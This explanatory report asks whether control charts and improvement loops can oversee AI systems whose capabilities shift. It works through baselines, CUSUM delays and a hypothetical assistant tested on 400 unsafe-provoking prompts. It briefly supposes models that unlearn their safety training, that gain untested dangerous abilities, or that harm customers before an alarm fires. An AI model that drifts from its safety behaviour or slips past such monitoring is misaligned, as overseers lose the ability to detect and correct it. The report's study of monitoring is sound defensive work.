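# Can process control methods govern AI systems whose capabilities shift abruptly?

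## Control charts, improvement loops and the case against using them on AI

Statistical process control (SPC) uses charts and tests on repeated measurements to detect when a process has changed. It grew out of telephone manufacturing in the 1920s. Its main tool is the control chart, which plots a measurement over time between limits calculated from its past variation. Quality managers usually pair the chart with an improvement loop, a repeated cycle of planning, doing, checking and correcting.

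Control charts and improvement loops now both appear in proposals for overseeing AI. tianpan.co's *Continuous Production Eval* (2026) recommends control charts for the quality of a language model's live answers, but it is a personal blog post and shows little more than interest among practitioners. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) proposes reviews on a fixed quarterly or half-yearly cycle for public agencies that use the most capable models. It is far from obvious that methods made for telephone parts suit software whose abilities can jump from one release to the next.

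### Shewhart's chart

The control chart dates from 1924, when Walter Shewhart of Bell Telephone Laboratories sketched one in a memo about a page long. He was dealing with the problem that mass-produced items are never all identical. Shewhart (1931), in *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product*, explained this with handwriting. A person who writes the letter *a* over and over never makes two exactly alike, however hard they try, yet the row is still recognizably theirs. His definition of control therefore allows for variation. A quantity is in statistical control when past experience lets us predict, within limits, how it will vary. "Within limits" means that we can give at least a rough probability that the next measurement will fall between those limits.

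Variation in a process has two kinds of cause. Common causes are part of the process itself, such as rough paper, uneven pencil lead and other small influences too numerous to list. Special causes are new influences on the process, such as a worn tool or a bad batch of material. Shewhart called these chance causes and assignable causes. The word "assignable" reflects his working assumption that an engineer who looks for such a cause can find and remove it. Looking costs money, though, and an engineer who looks for a reason behind every ordinary fluctuation will mostly find nothing.

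A control chart has a centre line at the average and two control limits, three standard deviations above and below it. The standard deviation measures how far a typical measurement is from the average. A point outside the limits is the signal to look for a special cause.

Shewhart chose three standard deviations on economic grounds rather than deriving the number. Narrow limits waste effort on trouble that isn't there, wide limits miss real trouble, and experience indicated that three was an acceptable compromise. A theorem of Chebyshev's guarantees that a stable process of any shape keeps at least eight ninths of its points within three standard deviations, but this bound is too loose to help much in choosing limits. If the measurements follow the normal distribution, or bell curve, chance alone puts a point outside the limits with probability 0.0027, according to *What are Control Charts?*,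 a page in the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards institute. That is one false alarm in about 370 points. Statisticians call this expected number of measurements before a false alarm the average run length.

One of Shewhart's own charts illustrates the rule. Inspectors checked about 483 pieces a month of one type of telephone apparatus and found 1.1 per cent defective over the year, which put the upper limit at 2.5 per cent. May (3.0 per cent) and October (2.8 per cent) exceeded it, and engineers later found at least some of the causes. A different type of apparatus had a similar average, but inspectors checked only about 149 pieces a month. A month with the same 2.8 per cent defective as in October stayed inside that chart's limits, which were wider because percentages vary more by chance in small samples.

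Shewhart's evidence that the rule worked came from manufacturing. For about thirty telephone items made in lots running into millions a year, he put the degree of control at 68 per cent in 1923–24, with 1.4 per cent of pieces defective. By late 1926, after engineers had traced and removed the causes behind the out-of-limit points, the degree of control had risen to 84 per cent and defects had fallen to 0.8 per cent. There was no comparison group, so some of that gain might have come anyway. Shewhart also saw that this result showed only that points outside the limits had causes worth finding, and left open whether points inside them did too. To examine that second question, he used measurements of a new insulating material. Several of the first measurements fell outside the limits, and researchers found and removed several causes. The next series stayed inside the limits, and considerable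 further searching found no more causes.

### A deployed assistant and 400 test prompts

A hypothetical company tests its customer-facing AI assistant every day with the same 400 prompts, written to provoke unsafe answers, and counts the failures. Over a long baseline period, which provides the reference measurements for setting the control limits, the assistant fails an average of 2 per cent of the prompts, or eight a day.

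If each prompt fails independently with probability *p*, the standard deviation of the daily failure rate over *n* prompts is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.02 × 0.98/400) = 0.007,

or 0.7 percentage points. Three of those above the average gives an upper control limit of 4.1 per cent. Since 4.1 per cent of 400 is 16.4, sixteen failures pass and seventeen raise an alarm. The lower limit would be slightly below zero, and Shewhart's practice in that case was to set it at zero, so this chart has no way of flagging a day that is unusually good.

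An unchanged assistant has a 0.34 per cent chance of seventeen or more failures on a given day, or one false alarm in about 300 days rather than one in 370. Counts of rare failures have a longer tail on the high side, and NIST warns that this raises the risk of crossing the upper limit by chance. The effect is larger in NIST's example, where the average is 0.8 defects and the risk rises from about 0.001 to 0.009.

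The formula also assumes that all 400 prompts are equally hard and that they fail independently. Real test sets break both assumptions. Some prompts almost always fail and others almost never do, which makes the daily count steadier than the formula implies. Similar prompts tend to fail together, which makes it less steady. The 0.7 is a decent first figure, but a company with months of data would do better to use the spread it had observed.

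The 4.1 per cent line reflects how the assistant behaves and is separate from the specification limit, which is the highest failure rate the company or a regulator will accept. If that limit were 1 per cent, an assistant that steadily failed 2 per cent of the prompts would be in statistical control but unacceptable every day. The chart can also miss small changes that matter. A rise from 2 to 3 per cent would usually stay under the line on any one day, so statisticians also use charts that add up evidence across days, such as the CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart.

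The improvement loop is usually called PDCA, for Plan-Do-Check-Act. Someone plans a change and sets a target, makes the change, checks the result against the target, and then keeps or corrects the change before starting the cycle again. The company might plan to halve the assistant's failures, retrain it, watch the daily count for a month, and then keep the retrained version or go back to the old one. A control chart helps with the checking, because without limits nobody can tell whether a drop from nine failures to six is an improvement or luck. *Integrating an ISO 30401-compliant Knowledge Management System* (2025) reports that the ISO 9000 family of quality standards has used the cycle since its 2000 version. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, follows the same pattern.

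### Three kinds of change

An "abrupt shift" in an AI system can be any of three quite different events, and they don't look alike on the chart.

A developer may release a new model with abilities its predecessor lacked. Researchers call a capability emergent when it is absent in smaller or earlier models and appears suddenly in larger or later ones. A new model has no track record, so the baseline and the test prompts both come from its predecessor. If the new assistant can find security holes in software and the old one couldn't, the 400 prompts probably don't test for that ability, and the count may stay at eight a day while the danger grows.

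Distribution shift can occur even when the model hasn't changed. One form is new inputs, such as when the company opens in another country or customers start pasting in legal contracts. Another is a change in how inputs relate to correct outputs, as when a tax law changes and last year's right answer becomes wrong. Because the 400 prompts are fixed, they don't reflect changes in what customers send, and the chart will stay flat unless the company also measures live traffic.

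Or someone may alter the deployed model. In this report, a model update is any change to the weights, settings or surrounding software, whether or not anyone announces it. After an update, the same 400 prompts are run on a different system, and the count can go from eight to twenty-five overnight. This event most resembles a worn tool in a factory. It also happens in steps, at least for now. Current language models are largely static once deployed, according to *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026), because learning new tasks tends to erode proficiency in old ones. Continual learning, in which a model's parameters keep changing over its lifetime, would produce changes with no release date, and the paper warns that it could let a previously safe model drift, for instance by unlearning its safety training.

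*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) draws a broader division, between changes in AI systems and changes in their use and in the society around them. It groups new models with altered ones. These are worth separating on a control chart, because an updated model can be compared with earlier data on the same chart, while a new model has no earlier data. In practice the two events overlap. A vendor that replaces a model with a stronger one under the same name, without notice, has made an update and introduced new abilities at once.

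### What it takes to govern

A measurement governs, as the word is used here, when it leads to a decision that binds someone. A control chart does this if seventeen failures oblige the company to take the assistant offline by evening and somebody can enforce that. The company is only monitoring the assistant if those failures turn a dashboard red and the product manager is free to ignore it.

In Shewhart's setting, there was little gap between finding a problem and being able to fix it, because the manufacturer that drew the chart also owned the machines. A company that rents its model from a developer can test it extensively and still be unable to fix the problems it finds. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports practitioners' views from workshops that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held in 2025. Participants wanted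 thresholds that would trigger corrective action or review, and said it was unclear what the plan was once a monitor had found an anomaly. Law can make some of this binding. According to *Update Opacity* (2026), the EU's AI Act imposes duties on the makers and users of high-risk systems, including continuous risk management, logging and human oversight. But a duty to monitor a system does not specify what anyone must do after a given number of failures.

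### The argument against

Doubts about taking SPC out of the factory are older than today's AI. The maturity models of the Software Engineering Institute, which rate how well organisations develop software, had included SPC for about nineteen years when Raczynski challenged its primacy there. The objection was that programming tasks mix different levels of skill, different components and different project conditions, so that a series of measurements doesn't come from one process at all. For AI the case can take the form of three premises and a conclusion:

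1. The methods need a stable process.
2. AI systems are not stable for long enough.
3. An alarm based on past variation therefore comes too late or means nothing.

Conclusion: process control methods cannot govern such systems.

The first premise goes back to Shewhart, who began from the postulate that not every system of unknown causes lets us predict the future from the past. Someone may well bet on the share of heads in a hundred coin tosses thirty years from now, but probably won't bet on the price of a favourite stock on the same day. Limits drawn around an average are of little use if the average keeps changing.

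"Long enough", in the second premise, covers both the time it takes to gather a baseline and the time the limits stay valid afterwards. If the company wants thirty days of counts before it draws its limits, and the vendor alters the model every three weeks, every baseline will mix at least two models. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, attributes the instability instead to the people and firms around the model, who adapt to whatever rules a regulator sets. Harm then moves to places where nobody is measuring, which can happen even if no one changes the model. Paz is criticising regulation that sorts AI systems into risk classes, not control charts, but the complaint is closely related because such rules assume an "otherwise stable technological object". The white paper relies on the general theory of complex systems and includes no measurements of an actual one. Paz proposes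 monitoring, learning and repeated revision, which is an improvement loop, so his critique, if it is right, weakens the case for fixed limits more than the case for loops.

The third premise contains two separate objections. The first is that an alarm can come too late. If a new ability lets the assistant help a customer do something irreversible on Monday, Tuesday's count can't prevent it. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, extends this concern to the possibility that AI kills us. It argues that people are good at trying a design, seeing what breaks and fixing it, so if AI does kill us, it will generally be in a world where that loop has failed for some reason. The second objection is that an alarm means nothing if the limits describe a system that no longer exists. Seventeen failures may be a new model's ordinary behaviour, and eight would not be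 reassuring either.

Some statisticians start from much the same facts and draw the opposite conclusion. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) argues that alarms and change-point detection (methods for finding when measurements start to behave differently) should be central to overseeing deployed language models because these models face changing contexts and interact with users and tools. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) concedes more to the critics. Current procedures make a monitoring team choose its metric in advance and keep it, even after the team has learned where trouble is likely to appear. The paper proposes a more flexible test that works like a series of bets against the hypothesis that nothing has changed.

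Each of the three premises can fail independently. Someone could accept that AI systems are unstable but deny that a control chart needs stability, because the chart's purpose is to show instability. Someone else could find a quantity that holds steady even while the model changes, or an alarm fast enough for the harm in question. The conclusion also goes beyond what the premises support, since they concern only stability and alarms. An improvement loop can impose binding requirements without any alarm, for example through a scheduled check that a model must pass before release.

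## What a stable process is, and whether an AI system can be one

The first premise in the case against process control is that its methods need a stable process. Shewhart required only that we can predict, within limits, how a quantity will vary. The word "stable" suggests a stricter requirement, that the quantity stay at one level, which most AI systems would eventually fail to meet.

This doesn't require the measurement to stay constant. One of his first examples of a predictable phenomenon is the distance a falling body covers in successive intervals of time. It falls roughly 5 metres in the first second, 15 in the second and 25 in the third, so the distance keeps increasing, but anyone with the formula can predict the next value.

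A process can also be in control and still perform badly, as with the assistant whose failure rate was steady but unacceptable. One of Shewhart's main examples is mortality. Nobody can say who will die next year, but the chance of dying between forty-five and fifty hardly changes in a large and fairly uniform population.

Later in the book he set a stricter condition, which he called statistical control. It requires a constant system of causes, so that the probability of any given result doesn't change over time. Trends, cycles and seasonal patterns therefore count as assignable causes. Premise 1 is close to true under this condition. The usual arithmetic also depends on the condition, because "one false alarm in 370 points" means little if the chance of crossing the limit changes from week to week.

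When a quantity follows a trend, its scatter around that trend can still meet the strict condition. Shewhart imagined measuring the growth of many separate populations of fruit flies. Each would follow roughly the same curve, with the counts at any age scattered around it. The populations keep changing, but the scatter may follow a fixed distribution, and a chart can plot it.

Some curve will fit almost any series. Shewhart reproduced the biologist Raymond Pearl's growth curve for the population of the United States, which closely matched past figures and predicted about 197 million people in 2100. The population passed that number in the 1960s. A good fit supports a prediction only if there is some reason to think that whatever produced the curve is still at work. Shewhart gave the same warning about processes with no trend. Past control is a guide to the future only if "the same essential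 conditions are maintained", and only further measurement can show whether they are.

### Setting the limits

*Monitoring univariate processes using control charts* (Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall, 2024) describes the two main phases of charting. In Phase I, engineers collect a baseline, search it for special causes, remove the ones they can identify, and estimate the average and the spread. In Phase II, they compare each new reading with limits based on those estimates. Processes are typically unstable in Phase I, and much of the purpose of that phase is to discover this, as Shewhart did with his insulating material. Premise 1 is therefore wrong about Phase I. It is stronger for Phase II, because engineers then rely on the limits to judge new readings.

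How long must the baseline be? Many studies of control charts avoid the question by assuming that the true average and spread are known, as Jensen, Jones-Farmer and colleagues (2006) pointed out in a review, *Effects of Parameter Estimation on Control Chart Properties*. Quesenberry (1992), in *On the Sample Size Problem for X and X Shewhart Control Charts*, tackled it by simulation. He drew a baseline from a perfectly stable process, calculated limits, ran the chart until a point fell outside them, and repeated this many times. The common advice was to collect 20 to 30 samples of five readings each. For charts that plot single readings, he got these results:

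| Readings in the baseline | Average readings before a false alarm | Standard deviation of that number | Average readings to catch a shift of one standard deviation | Average readings to catch a shift of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,106 | 8,923 | 91 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 574 | 1,218 | 60 | 2.1 |
| 300 | 428 | 561 | 47 | 2.0 |
| 2,000 | 379 | 398 | 45 | 2.0 |
| True values known | 370 | 370 | 44 | 2.0 |

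A short baseline lengthens the average wait for a false alarm, but a few very long waits pull that average up, and many charts give false alarms early. After thirty daily counts, the company with 400 test prompts will typically misestimate its true 2 per cent failure rate by about 0.13 percentage points. If the estimate is that much too low, the alarm goes off at sixteen failures instead of seventeen, and false alarms come every 131 days on average. If it is that much too high, the alarm goes off at eighteen, and they come every 710 days. The average of the two is 420 days, longer than the 300 or so with the correct limit, yet a company with the low estimate gets false alarms more than twice as often as it would with that limit.

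Quesenberry recommended a baseline of at least 300 single readings. *On the Design of Control Charts with Guaranteed Conditional Performance* (Does, Goedhart and Woodall, 2020) says that this falls short "by a wide margin" of guaranteeing the performance of a chart with known values. His figures average over many users, but each user has only one baseline. Zwetsloot and colleagues call the samples needed for that guarantee "impractically large". The 2020 paper favours adjusting the limits instead so that, for example, nine users in ten get at least the promised run between false alarms. This usually makes the chart somewhat less sensitive. *Performance Analysis of Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts When Parameters Are Estimated* (Jones, Champ and Rigdon) studied charts that give recent readings the most weight, and found that estimated limits without such an adjustment can cause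 many more false alarms and also make real changes harder to detect.

For abrupt shifts, though, the last column of the table is the most relevant. With a baseline of fifty readings, a jump of three standard deviations takes an average of 2.3 readings to detect, compared with 2.0 with perfect knowledge of the process. Long baselines matter mostly for detecting small shifts and for knowing how often false alarms will occur. Someone concerned mainly with large jumps can therefore start with far fewer readings if they accept an uncertain rate of false alarms.

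### Charts for short runs

Factories that make forty of one part and then switch to another had this problem long before AI companies did. One solution is the self-starting chart, which has no separate baseline. It compares each new reading with the average and spread of all the earlier ones, then adds the reading to that pool unless it caused an alarm. Quesenberry's version, the Q-chart, can start at the third reading and allows for the uncertainty of estimates based on so few readings. To count as a three-sigma event, the third reading must differ from the average of the first two by almost 290 times their standard deviation. For the tenth reading, the threshold is about 4.5 times the standard deviation of the first nine.

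Zwetsloot and colleagues warn that self-starting charts rest on strict assumptions that can be impossible to verify, and that their performance depends on the early estimates. Updating those estimates also carries a risk. If the process changes early and no alarm sounds, the changed readings are included in later estimates, and the chart's baseline gradually shifts toward them.

Another method is to plot deviations from a target. A machine might turn a batch of 20 mm shafts and then a batch of 35 mm shafts, with too few of either for separate charts. If the engineer plots each shaft's difference from its intended diameter, both batches fit on one chart, provided the machine's errors are about the same size for both. A company with a dozen customised assistants could plot each one's failure rate minus its expected rate. But it would need to know the expected rate, which, unlike a shaft's intended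 diameter, isn't specified in a design drawing.

Regression charts deal with an expected value that moves. As a cutting tool wears, the shafts it makes get steadily thicker, so the engineer fits a line to the drift and plots how far each shaft is from the line. An alarm then means the wear is no longer following its usual trend. More generally, analysts can chart residuals, the differences between readings and a fitted model's predictions. Zwetsloot and colleagues advise splitting the baseline, using the earlier readings to fit the model and the later ones to set the limits. They note that health care analysts commonly adjust for risk before monitoring outcomes, so that a hospital doesn't look worse merely because it takes sicker patients. An AI team could similarly adjust for the difficulty of its prompts.

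### How much an unchanged model varies

A frozen model running on fixed prompts is the closest AI equivalent to a machine that makes the same part over and over. The company sends the same 400 prompts to the same weights every day and tries to predict the number of failures.

Even so, the answers vary. Language models normally choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the model should always choose the most likely word and so give the same answer every time. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, tested this by sending each prompt to two small models twenty or thirty times and dividing the number of distinct answers by the number of runs. At temperature zero, the result was 0.24 for gpt-4o-mini, which runs on OpenAI's servers, and 0.09 for llama3.1-8b, which Nicholson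 ran locally. Thirty identical answers would score 0.03, so 0.09 means two or three wordings per prompt. At a temperature of 0.7, both models scored 0.99, which means the wording was new almost every time.

That is less serious than it sounds, because Nicholson measured wording, not correctness. A failure chart depends on how much the outcomes vary, and two differently worded refusals are the same outcome. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates variation between a model's answers to the same question from variation due to drawing easier or harder questions. If the questions never change, only the variation between answers affects the daily score.

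Suppose four of the company's 400 prompts fail every day, and the other 396 are equally likely to fail and average four failures a day between them. The average is still eight, but half of those failures never vary, so the standard deviation falls from 2.8 failures to 2.0. Three-sigma limits would then flag a day with fourteen failures, while a company using the standard formula would not flag a day until it had seventeen. Wang also points out that the steadier count describes these particular prompts and may not carry over to others.

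In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) tested whether a frozen model's average performance stays constant over time. They gave one version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours from August to the end of October 2025, and scored the 6,930 answers on a scale from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.63, with no significant drift over the three months. However, scores rose and fell in daily and weekly rhythms, which accounted for about 20 per cent of the variance in the series and moved the score by up to 0.14 from peak to trough. They suspect that these rhythms arise because providers take shortcuts when their servers are busy, but they didn't test this.

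The rhythms need to be replicated before anyone builds a control chart around them. The study covered one problem and one model, and it found no peak at exactly 24 hours. Tschisgale and Wulff explain the missing peak as a daily rhythm that changes shape over the week. Such a rhythm should produce peaks at 21 and 28 hours, and they found peaks at 21 and 30.9 hours. *Agents of Discovery* (2025) reports a smaller check, in which a system of agents built on GPT-4.1 repeated its task over five days. Successful runs had fairly steady average results, but the number of failed runs varied, with five on Monday and four on Wednesday. Five days are too few to reveal a weekly pattern.

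Even if the rhythms are real, a frozen model on fixed prompts still meets Shewhart's wider definition because a cycle is predictable, though it breaks his stricter condition. The company can test at the same hour on the same weekday, or chart the difference between each score and the one it expects at that hour.

### Systems that don't hold still

A company that rents its model through a provider's interface can repeat a request exactly but can't be sure the same model will answer. The provider may replace the weights, or send requests to a compressed copy at busy times, which is one of the shortcuts Tschisgale and Wulff have in mind. The company can still predict how the service will behave as long as the provider doesn't change it. Shewhart's manufacturers depended on their suppliers similarly, and he listed differences in the source of raw material among the assignable causes. A control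 chart is meant to detect events like an unannounced change by the provider, and a before-and-after test can then measure the size of the change.

Shewhart trusted a steady process to remain steady only when there was no prior reason to believe that an assignable cause had entered. A release note announcing a change is such a reason, so after reading one, the company shouldn't assume that the old limits still describe the system, even if the next few counts look normal.

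An agent with memory is harder to treat as a stable process. Suppose the assistant keeps notes on past customers and consults them before it answers. The system that gets Friday's 400 prompts then has more notes than the one that got Monday's, and the test itself may add to them. The company could wipe the memory before each test to restore the frozen model, but then it wouldn't be testing the version that customers use. Nicholson tried a very simple kind of memory by feeding each answer into the next prompt. At temperature zero the share of distinct answers barely changed (0.20 for gpt-4o-mini and 0.10 for llama3.1-8b), but each prompt carried over only one earlier answer, which is far less than months of notes.

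A better approach is to repeat the agent's whole history. The company could start fifty copies, give each a similar stream of work, and test them all after 100 tasks, 1,000 tasks and so on. It could then predict how failures change with an agent's age and look for copies that depart from the usual pattern, much as Shewhart imagined for his fruit flies. This is easiest with learning agents in simulation, which researchers can restart at will. A single agent with one long history among real customers may have no comparable group. The company could still use its recent behaviour to predict the next day's, but nobody would have seen what usually happens to such an agent after a year.

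For a series of models, the repeated process is the developer's whole effort of training and releasing a model. Each release gives one data point, and at best one could predict a trend in some score measured on every model. At three releases a year, collecting 300 readings would take a century. A self-starting chart could begin sooner, but at the tenth release it would still need a departure of about 4.5 standard deviations to signal, even without having to estimate a slope. Pearl's problem also applies, because if the developer changes the training method between releases, a good fit to the earlier models is weak evidence that the next one will fall near the trend line.

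### Whether a version lives long enough

Tschisgale and Wulff tested a frozen version of GPT-4o dated August 2024, which OpenAI was still serving at the end of October 2025, nearly fifteen months later. At their rate of eight readings a day, a baseline of 300 readings takes about 38 days, or roughly a twelfth of that period. A company that takes one reading a day would need 300 days, or two thirds of the period. Other versions may last longer or for a much shorter time.

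If the vendor alters the model every three weeks, eight readings a day yield only 168 before the next change. Hourly readings would reach 300 in twelve and a half days, leaving about eight days for monitoring. But fifty readings are enough to catch large jumps almost as fast as a perfect chart, and collecting them takes just over six days at eight a day. That leaves two weeks of useful monitoring with each version, though the false alarm rate is less certain.

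A company can run the same test on software as often as it is willing to pay for, which was not possible with telephone parts. It could collect all 300 readings, or 120,000 answers, in an afternoon. This would measure the randomness of individual answers very well but would miss any variation between days. If performance does follow the working week, limits set on a quiet Sunday will be wrong by Tuesday. A developer can do better by collecting the baseline over several weeks before release, while the finished model is frozen and nobody depends on it yet.

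So premise 1 is too strong. Process control requires a predictable pattern, which may be a level, a trend, or a relation such as the one between an agent's age and its failures. It also requires some reason to expect that pattern to last beyond the data in which it was found. A frozen model usually meets both requirements. A series of new models may show a trend, but with very little reason to expect it to continue.

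## Detecting a change: the trade between false alarms and delay

Even when a control chart has meaningful limits, its alarm may come too late, which is part of the third premise of the case against process control. The delay depends on the rule for raising the alarm, and statisticians have worked out the shortest delay any rule can achieve.

In change detection, an alarm is treated as a stopping time, which is a rule that decides after each measurement whether to stop and declare a change, using only the measurements so far. Stopping on the first day with seventeen or more failures is such a rule, but stopping on the worst day of the year is not, because nobody can identify that day until the year is over.

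Two measures of how well such a rule works are the average run length (ARL) before a false alarm and the detection delay, which is the number of measurements between a real change and the alarm. Raising a rule's threshold lengthens both. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with simulated readings whose average rises by a tenth of a standard deviation after the 500th, too little to notice on a plot. A cumulative chart with a threshold of 2 detects the rise 60 readings later. A threshold of 1 would detect it much sooner but would cause a false alarm at reading 112.

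### Adding up the evidence

Shewhart's chart is slow to catch small changes because it uses only the latest reading. The CUSUM chart, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps a running total instead. To set one up, the company with the 400 test prompts first picks a failure rate worth catching, say 6 per cent, to compare with the usual 2 per cent. A failure is three times as likely at 6 per cent as at 2 per cent, so each failure adds ln 3, or 1.10, to the total. A pass is slightly less likely (94 per cent against 98), so each pass adds ln(0.94/0.98), which is −0.042. If the total falls below zero, the company resets it to zero. In symbols,

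*W*ₙ = max(0, *W*ₙ₋₁ + *Z*ₙ), starting from *W*₀ = 0,

where *Z*ₙ is the score for prompt *n*. The alarm goes off when *W* reaches a threshold *h*.

Suppose the total is zero and the assistant fails a prompt, which raises the total to 1.10. Twenty passes bring it down to 0.27, and another failure raises it to 1.36. When the assistant fails one prompt in fifty, the 49 passes between failures subtract 2.04, more than a failure adds, so the total keeps returning to zero. At a failure rate of 6 per cent, the roughly sixteen passes between failures subtract only about 0.65, less than a failure adds, so the total climbs. Without the floor at zero, a long run of good results would push the total below zero and delay a later alarm.

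*SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) describes a risk-adjusted CUSUM for hospitals. The company could use this method to adjust for each prompt's difficulty. If a change multiplies every prompt's odds of failing by 3.1, a failure adds 1.14 to the total when the prompt normally fails one time in a thousand, but only 0.42 when it normally fails half the time.

The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) is a simpler way to use past readings. Each new value is λ times the latest reading plus (1 − λ) times the previous value, so older readings gradually lose weight. With λ = 0.2, the average of the company's daily failure rates has a third of the standard deviation of a single day's rate, so an upper limit three standard deviations above the mean is 2.7 per cent instead of 4.1. If the true rate rose to 3 per cent, the average would typically exceed that limit on the sixth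 day.

The Shiryaev–Roberts chart uses the same evidence as CUSUM but combines it differently. Its value after each prompt is

*R*ₙ = (1 + *R*ₙ₋₁) × Λₙ, starting from *R*₀ = 0,

where Λ is 3 for a failure and 0.959 for a pass. This adds together the evidence for every possible starting point of the change, while CUSUM keeps only the strongest. When nothing has changed, *R* grows by an average of one per prompt, so a threshold of one million guarantees an ARL of at least a million prompts.

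### The best possible delay

The main result on how quickly a rule can detect a change came from the Caltech statistician Gary Lorden in 1971. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024) explain in *Beyond boundaries* that he judged each stopping rule by its worst-case delay, which is the expected delay when the change comes at the least favourable moment, after the least favourable earlier readings. He compared all rules whose ARL is at least γ. As γ grows, the ratio of CUSUM's worst-case delay to the shortest that any of these rules can achieve approaches 1. In 1986, Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal for every γ, not only in the limit.

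The size of the shortest delay depends on how different the readings look after the change. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures this as the average evidence that one reading from the new distribution provides against the old one. For pass/fail results with an old failure rate *p*₀ and a new one *p*₁, it is

*D* = *p*₁ ln(*p*₁/*p*₀) + (1 − *p*₁) ln((1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀)).

It is zero only if the two rates are the same. For a large ARL, the shortest worst-case delay is roughly

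ln(ARL) / *D*.

Lorden's proof shows where the logarithm comes from. It uses a procedure that starts a new test at every prompt and raises the alarm as soon as any test declares a change. If each test has at most a one-in-a-million chance of ever declaring a change wrongly, the procedure has an ARL of at least a million. A test meets that limit by waiting until its evidence totals ln(1,000,000), or 13.8, and after a change the evidence grows by an average of *D* per prompt. CUSUM with a threshold of 13.8 is equivalent to running all these tests. Lorden also proved that, to a first approximation, no other rule can do better on the same data.

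The theorems assume that the readings are independent, that we know both distributions, and that the process changes once and stays changed. *Optimality of Non-Restarting CUSUM charts* (Lau and Gandy, 2012) relaxed the last assumption. In a factory, someone repairs the machine after an alarm and restarts the chart at zero. A hospital can't be reset this way, and a company that can't repair its rented model is in a similar position. Lau and Gandy let the chart keep running after an alarm and gave it an upper limit as well as a lower one, so that it can fall again soon after the problem ends. They proved a version of the optimality result for processes that switch back and forth between two known distributions.

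Which chart is best also depends on the criterion. *On Optimality Properties of the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (Pollak and Tartakovsky, 2007) proved that the Shiryaev–Roberts chart has the shortest average delay when the change comes only after a long period with many false alarms. That may describe an assistant in its third year of service better than Lorden's worst case does. However, *Numerical Comparison of CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky, 2009) found that on normally distributed readings the CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts charts differ significantly only for small changes. Shewhart's chart, the oldest of the three, maximises the chance of an alarm on the first reading after the change, according to Xie and colleagues, so it is the best choice if any later alarm would be useless.

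### Delays for the assistant

Suppose the company wants an ARL of one million prompts. At 400 prompts a day, false alarms would be 2,500 days, or about 6.8 years, apart on average. The logarithmic law is only approximate at this size, but approximations in the style of Abraham Wald, who founded sequential testing in the 1940s, are more accurate.

For a rise from 2 to 6 per cent, the CUSUM total changes by these average amounts per prompt:

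- after the change, it rises by *D*₁ = 0.06 × 1.0986 − 0.94 × 0.0417 = 0.0267, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence;
- before the change, it falls by *D*₀ = 0.98 × 0.0417 − 0.02 × 1.0986 = 0.0189, apart from the effect of the floor.

The run length and the delay are then roughly

ARL ≈ (*e*ʰ − *h* − 1) / *D*₀ and delay ≈ (*h* − 1 + *e*⁻ʰ) / *D*₁.

The first formula works because, while nothing has changed, *e*ᵂ − *W* − 1 grows by about *D*₀ per prompt on average. It starts at zero and reaches *e*ʰ − *h* − 1 when the alarm goes off, so dividing *e*ʰ − *h* − 1 by *D*₀ gives the expected number of prompts before an alarm. The second formula follows from the same argument with *e*⁻ᵂ + *W* − 1. Both formulas apply when the total starts at zero, which is the worst case for CUSUM.

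An ARL of one million requires *e*ʰ − *h* − 1 = 18,867, which gives *h* = 9.85. The delay is then 8.85/0.0267, or about 330 prompts. The same steps for two other changes, each with a chart designed for it, give:

| New failure rate | Divergence per prompt | Threshold *h* | Delay in prompts | Delay in days of testing | Failures by then | ln(ARL)/*D*, for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.0022 | 7.58 | 2,970 | 7.4 | 89 | 6,240 |
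| 6% | 0.0267 | 9.85 | 330 | 0.8 | 20 | 517 |
| 20% | 0.298 | 11.94 | 37 | 0.1 | 7 | 46 |

The formulas don't account for how far the last failure takes the total past the threshold. Including this would make the estimated false alarms somewhat rarer and the estimated delays somewhat longer. The effect is largest in the 20 per cent case, where one failure adds 2.3 to the total.

An abrupt change is therefore easier to detect than a slight one. A jump to 20 per cent, the kind of sudden, large change that critics usually cite, takes about seven failures to detect. On test prompts those failures harm nobody, but on live traffic they would be unsafe answers to customers. The rise to 3 per cent is harder to detect and takes a week of testing. If the assumptions hold, no other method with the same prompts and the same ARL can have a shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM.

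Adding up evidence over several days lets the CUSUM catch small changes much sooner than a Shewhart chart. A Shewhart chart that signals at nineteen failures a day gives a false alarm about every 1,790 days, which is more often than the CUSUM, yet it still takes about 28 days on average to catch a rise to 3 per cent. For a jump to 20 per cent, or about 80 failures a day, either chart would signal on the first day.

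Making false alarms rarer also adds little delay. Multiplying the ARL by ten raises the threshold by ln 10, or about 2.3, which delays detection by about 1,040 prompts for the rise to 3 per cent, 86 for the rise to 6 per cent, and 8 for the jump to 20 per cent.

### When nobody knows the new failure rate

These delays all assume that the company designed its chart for the change that occurred. Pollak and Tartakovsky acknowledge that the new distribution is unknown in practice, and they describe the simple theory as a benchmark for the best one can hope for.

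A wrong guess about the new failure rate can greatly delay the alarm. On the chart designed for 6 per cent, the total tends to climb only if the true failure rate is above 3.65 per cent. At 3 per cent the total tends to fall, and by the same kind of approximation an alarm takes about 10,000 prompts instead of 2,970. Guessing too low adds much less delay. The chart designed for 3 per cent detects a jump to 20 per cent in about 100 prompts, compared with 37 for the ideal chart. A company that can run only one chart should therefore design it for the smallest change it cares about.

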